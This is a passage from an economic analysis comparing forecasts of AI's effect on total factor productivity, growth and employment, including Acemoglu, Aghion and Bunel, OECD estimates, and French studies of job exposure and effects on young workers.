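| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

(Acemoglu's column gives 0.70 per cent instead of 0.66 because 57 per cent of 27 is 15.4, slightly above the saving he used.)

The gap comes from differences in three inputs. Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposure is three times Acemoglu's, their share of profitable tasks is about twice his, and their saving is one and a half times his. Multiplied together, these ratios make their estimate almost ten times his.

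Acemoglu's estimate of exposure is better supported. Aghion and Bunel's figure of 60 per cent comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, not the tasks people do, and they had to assume that it would also hold as a share of GDP. Two studies that looked at tasks directly estimated exposure at 18.5 and 19.9 per cent.

Aghion and Bunel have the better case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from research on computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get any cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, the share rises to about 50 per cent in ten years, and if they halve every year it reaches about 80 per cent. Doan, Levy and Storchan cite an even faster fall in the cost of running models. At that rate the price of computing would soon hardly matter, though firms would still have to pay people to install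 the software and check its work.

Combining 19.9 per cent exposure, 80 per cent profitability and a 40 per cent saving gives a TFP gain of 3.6 per cent over ten years. That is five times Acemoglu's result and about half Aghion and Bunel's.

Aghion and Bunel also took an approach closer to Doan's and compared AI with earlier technologies. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 per cent a year before the First World War to 3.1 per cent in 1921–1932, as electricity spread through industry. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent with the digital boom of 1996–2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. This estimate is generous because it attributes the whole acceleration to one technology. Growth also slowed again in both cases.

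The historical parallel is much less useful for predicting when the change will come. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because early electric factories still drove all their machines from one central shaft. Owners could rearrange the machines only once each had its own motor. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's gains within a few years because they count the thirty years from the 1990s, with the rise of machine learning. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put the gains in the 2050s.

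### Newer forecasts

OECD forecasts fall between Acemoglu's and the most optimistic ones. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put the American TFP gain at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year, and the gain in other G7 countries at up to 50% smaller. The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* puts the labour productivity gain in the most exposed countries at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

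The top of that range requires AI to improve further and to spread as fast as mobile phones did, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). With slow adoption, the gain is 0.2 to 0.4 points. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by only 0.6 per cent a year between 2014 and 2023, so even the smaller gains matter to a finance minister, and an extra 1.3 points would more than triple the growth rate.

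The OECD's latest figure is no higher, although AI has improved a great deal. In its December 2026 outlook, it estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 points a year if people use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Fewer than 10 per cent of individuals use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise their work around it. The OECD's ranges suggest that adoption is now a bigger constraint than ability, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue. They don't show that the OECD has become more pessimistic, because they rest on different assumptions.

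Labour productivity growth across the OECD doubled from 0.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.2 per cent in 2024, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment*. The OECD thinks part of the recent growth may come from AI-related investment, which would not count towards total factor productivity (TFP).

Other forecasters get different results depending on what they count:

- Jonathan Haskel's central estimate is up to 1 point a year of labour productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted him as a speaker. He and Carol Corrado based it on trends in software, research and other intangible investment. It supports Doan, Levy and Storchan's fear that Europe will gain less, but not their view that a shortage of data centres is the main reason.
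- BNP Paribas, the French bank, reported a scenario in September 2025 in which AI raises global TFP by 2.4 per cent over ten years and GDP by 4 per cent. With only partial adoption, GDP rises by about 1.3 per cent.
- Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add just under 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth, over the ten years *after* widespread adoption. If AI becomes ubiquitous in 2030–2035, as Doan, Levy and Storchan expect, that decade would end between 2040 and 2045.

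Some of the larger forecasts depend on questionable arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates Acemoglu's calculation using experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. It multiplies 19.9 per cent of tasks by a projected productivity gain of 175.1 per cent and a labour share of 57 per cent to get about 20 per cent over ten years. But this treats the productivity gain as a cost saving, and no cost can fall by more than 100 per cent. A worker who produces 175 per cent more per hour needs 64 per cent less time for each piece of work. Using 64 per cent as the saving reduces the result to about 7 per cent, even if every exposed task is profitable to hand to AI.

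The case for much faster growth depends on AI eventually doing nearly all work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by the computation they require and assume technology automates ever harder ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive work a person can.) If human tasks have no maximum difficulty, people always have some work left that machines can't do. If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it. Wages rise in the early stages of automation and fall in the later ones.

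This is the closest formal argument to Doan, Levy and Storchan's claim that compute will matter as much as coal, although they limit their forecast to particular kinds of task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, summarises a reason Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give to expect slower growth. In their model, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the work that improves most slowly holds back the rest, as when lawyers draft ten times as fast but still have to wait for a judge.

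### Doan's claims in the same formula

Doan has given no growth rate, so these calculations illustrate his claims and are not his forecasts. Suppose AI affects half of all tasks in the economy within ten years, which roughly fits the bolder summary of the 2025 paper. If it cuts the cost of those tasks by 14.4 per cent, as Acemoglu assumes, TFP rises by 7.2 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent a year. This is eleven times Acemoglu's result and close to Aghion and Bunel's.

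The version in the body of the paper covers only routine cognitive tasks and leads to a smaller gain. If such tasks made up 30 per cent of the economy (an invented figure), half of them would account for 15 per cent of the economy, and TFP would rise by 2.2 per cent over the decade.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution implies far more. Income per person in Britain roughly doubled in the hundred years to 1870. Historians' estimates vary, but a doubling is accurate enough to show what happens when the same gain takes less time:

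| Time taken to double income | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% |
| 20 years | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 7.2% |

AI that affects half of all tasks would therefore add about as much to growth each year as Britain achieved during the Industrial Revolution, but for ten years instead of a hundred. To match the whole century's growth in a decade, the economy would have to grow ten times as fast.

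Extra investment would narrow the gap only slightly. In the scenario BNP Paribas reported, GDP rises about 1.7 times as much as TFP. At that ratio, a 7.2 per cent rise in TFP would raise GDP by 12 per cent, still far from a doubling.

Just to match Britain's gain, AI would have to do half of the economy's work for free. Total costs would then halve, and the same resources could produce twice as much.

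Doan's task forecast could thus come true with less than one point of extra growth a year. A compressed industrial revolution would need something the formula leaves out, such as a stream of new inventions. Aghion and Bunel also exclude the production of ideas from their estimates. They think it could raise growth permanently, but find the effect hard to quantify. New ideas would be a better basis for Doan's comparison, but the policy paper mostly describes faster or cheaper ways of doing existing work.

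The case for European data centres doesn't depend on the comparison. Aghion supports almost the same compute target as Doan, Levy and Storchan, although his own estimates of extra growth from AI are around one percentage point a year.

### Employment

Doan has not forecast job losses, and economists have so far detected few caused by AI in national figures. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America, a human resources magazine. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, *Fortune* reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

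Companies' explanations aren't always reliable. In a study for the French Treasury, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 59 per cent of American companies admitted giving AI as the reason for hiring freezes. On the other hand, layoff counts leave out people whom companies would have hired without AI.

Those missing hires may be mostly young. Chopard and colleagues cite American research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers between November 2022 and July 2025. A Danish study found no such effect. In France, employment in IT and information services fell by 3 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025, entirely because of a drop among people under 30. The French statistics office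 did not establish that AI was the cause, and young people's employment usually falls first when the economy weakens.

International evidence is similar. Unemployment among 20- to 30-year-olds in AI-exposed roles rose by about 3 percentage points in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), although the OECD also found that firms were short of people with digital skills. In surveys for the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which covered 14 countries, few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts. The risk appeared greater for early-career and low-skilled workers.

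Doan's forecast gives particular reason to worry about young workers, because junior staff do much of the routine cognitive work. If AI takes over that work, firms may save money at first but later find that they have trained too few people for senior posts. Doan, Levy and Storchan don't discuss this.

Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI vary too widely to settle the matter. Chopard and colleagues give a range of 5 to 60 per cent, drawing partly on a 2025 review by Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance. Some studies count every job AI could change, while others count only those in which it could do a large share of the tasks.

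An estimate by Axelle Arquié and two colleagues is easier to compare with Doan's forecast because it covers tasks. According to the Treasury study, they calculate that generative AI could currently automate 3.8 per cent of the work done in France, rising to 16.3 per cent in two to five years. That would be compatible with the version of Doan's forecast in the body of his text if routine cognitive tasks made up about 30 per cent of all work. But they estimate what AI could automate, not what people will use it for.

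Arquié also told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that AI can now automate complex cognitive tasks, not just routine ones. If she is right, Doan and his co-authors were too cautious in limiting the body version to routine work. She recommended humility and planning for several scenarios, including one with a massive shock to employment.

French research also suggests that AI will affect exposed professions in different ways. In Antonin Bergeaud's ranking, which the Treasury study reproduces, telemarketers are the most exposed and the easiest to replace. Lawyers, architects and doctors are exposed too, but AI is more likely to complement their work. This makes the automatic contracts in the policy paper less likely to put most lawyers out of work.

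Aghion, Bunel and four co-authors studied how French firms use AI. According to a summary by Chopard and colleagues, they found that AI can help sustain employment even in occupations where it could replace some tasks, particularly when firms use it for cybersecurity or to improve production. Other studies have found that firms adopting AI sell more and create more jobs than they cut. But these firms may take some of those sales from competitors, so their growth doesn't prove that employment is growing across the economy.

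The Treasury study includes estimates that a 1 per cent fall in the price of software or graphic design raises demand for it by more than 1 per cent. Cheaper software could therefore mean more work for programmers, provided that customers still need them to produce it.

The table compares the forecast Doan signed with four others. An empty cell means that the forecasters gave no figure or clear expectation.

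| Forecast | Tasks affected | Size of the gain | Date | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doan, Levy and Storchan | Most routine cognitive tasks | | 2030–2035 | |
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of the economy | TFP up 0.66% in total | Ten years from 2024 | |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% of the economy | TFP up 6.8% in total | Ten years from 2024 | |
| OECD outlook, reported by Xinhua | | 0.2–0.6 points a year | | No overall fall so far |
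| Arquié and colleagues, cited by Chopard and colleagues | 16.3% of work in France at risk of automation | | Two to five years from 2026 | |
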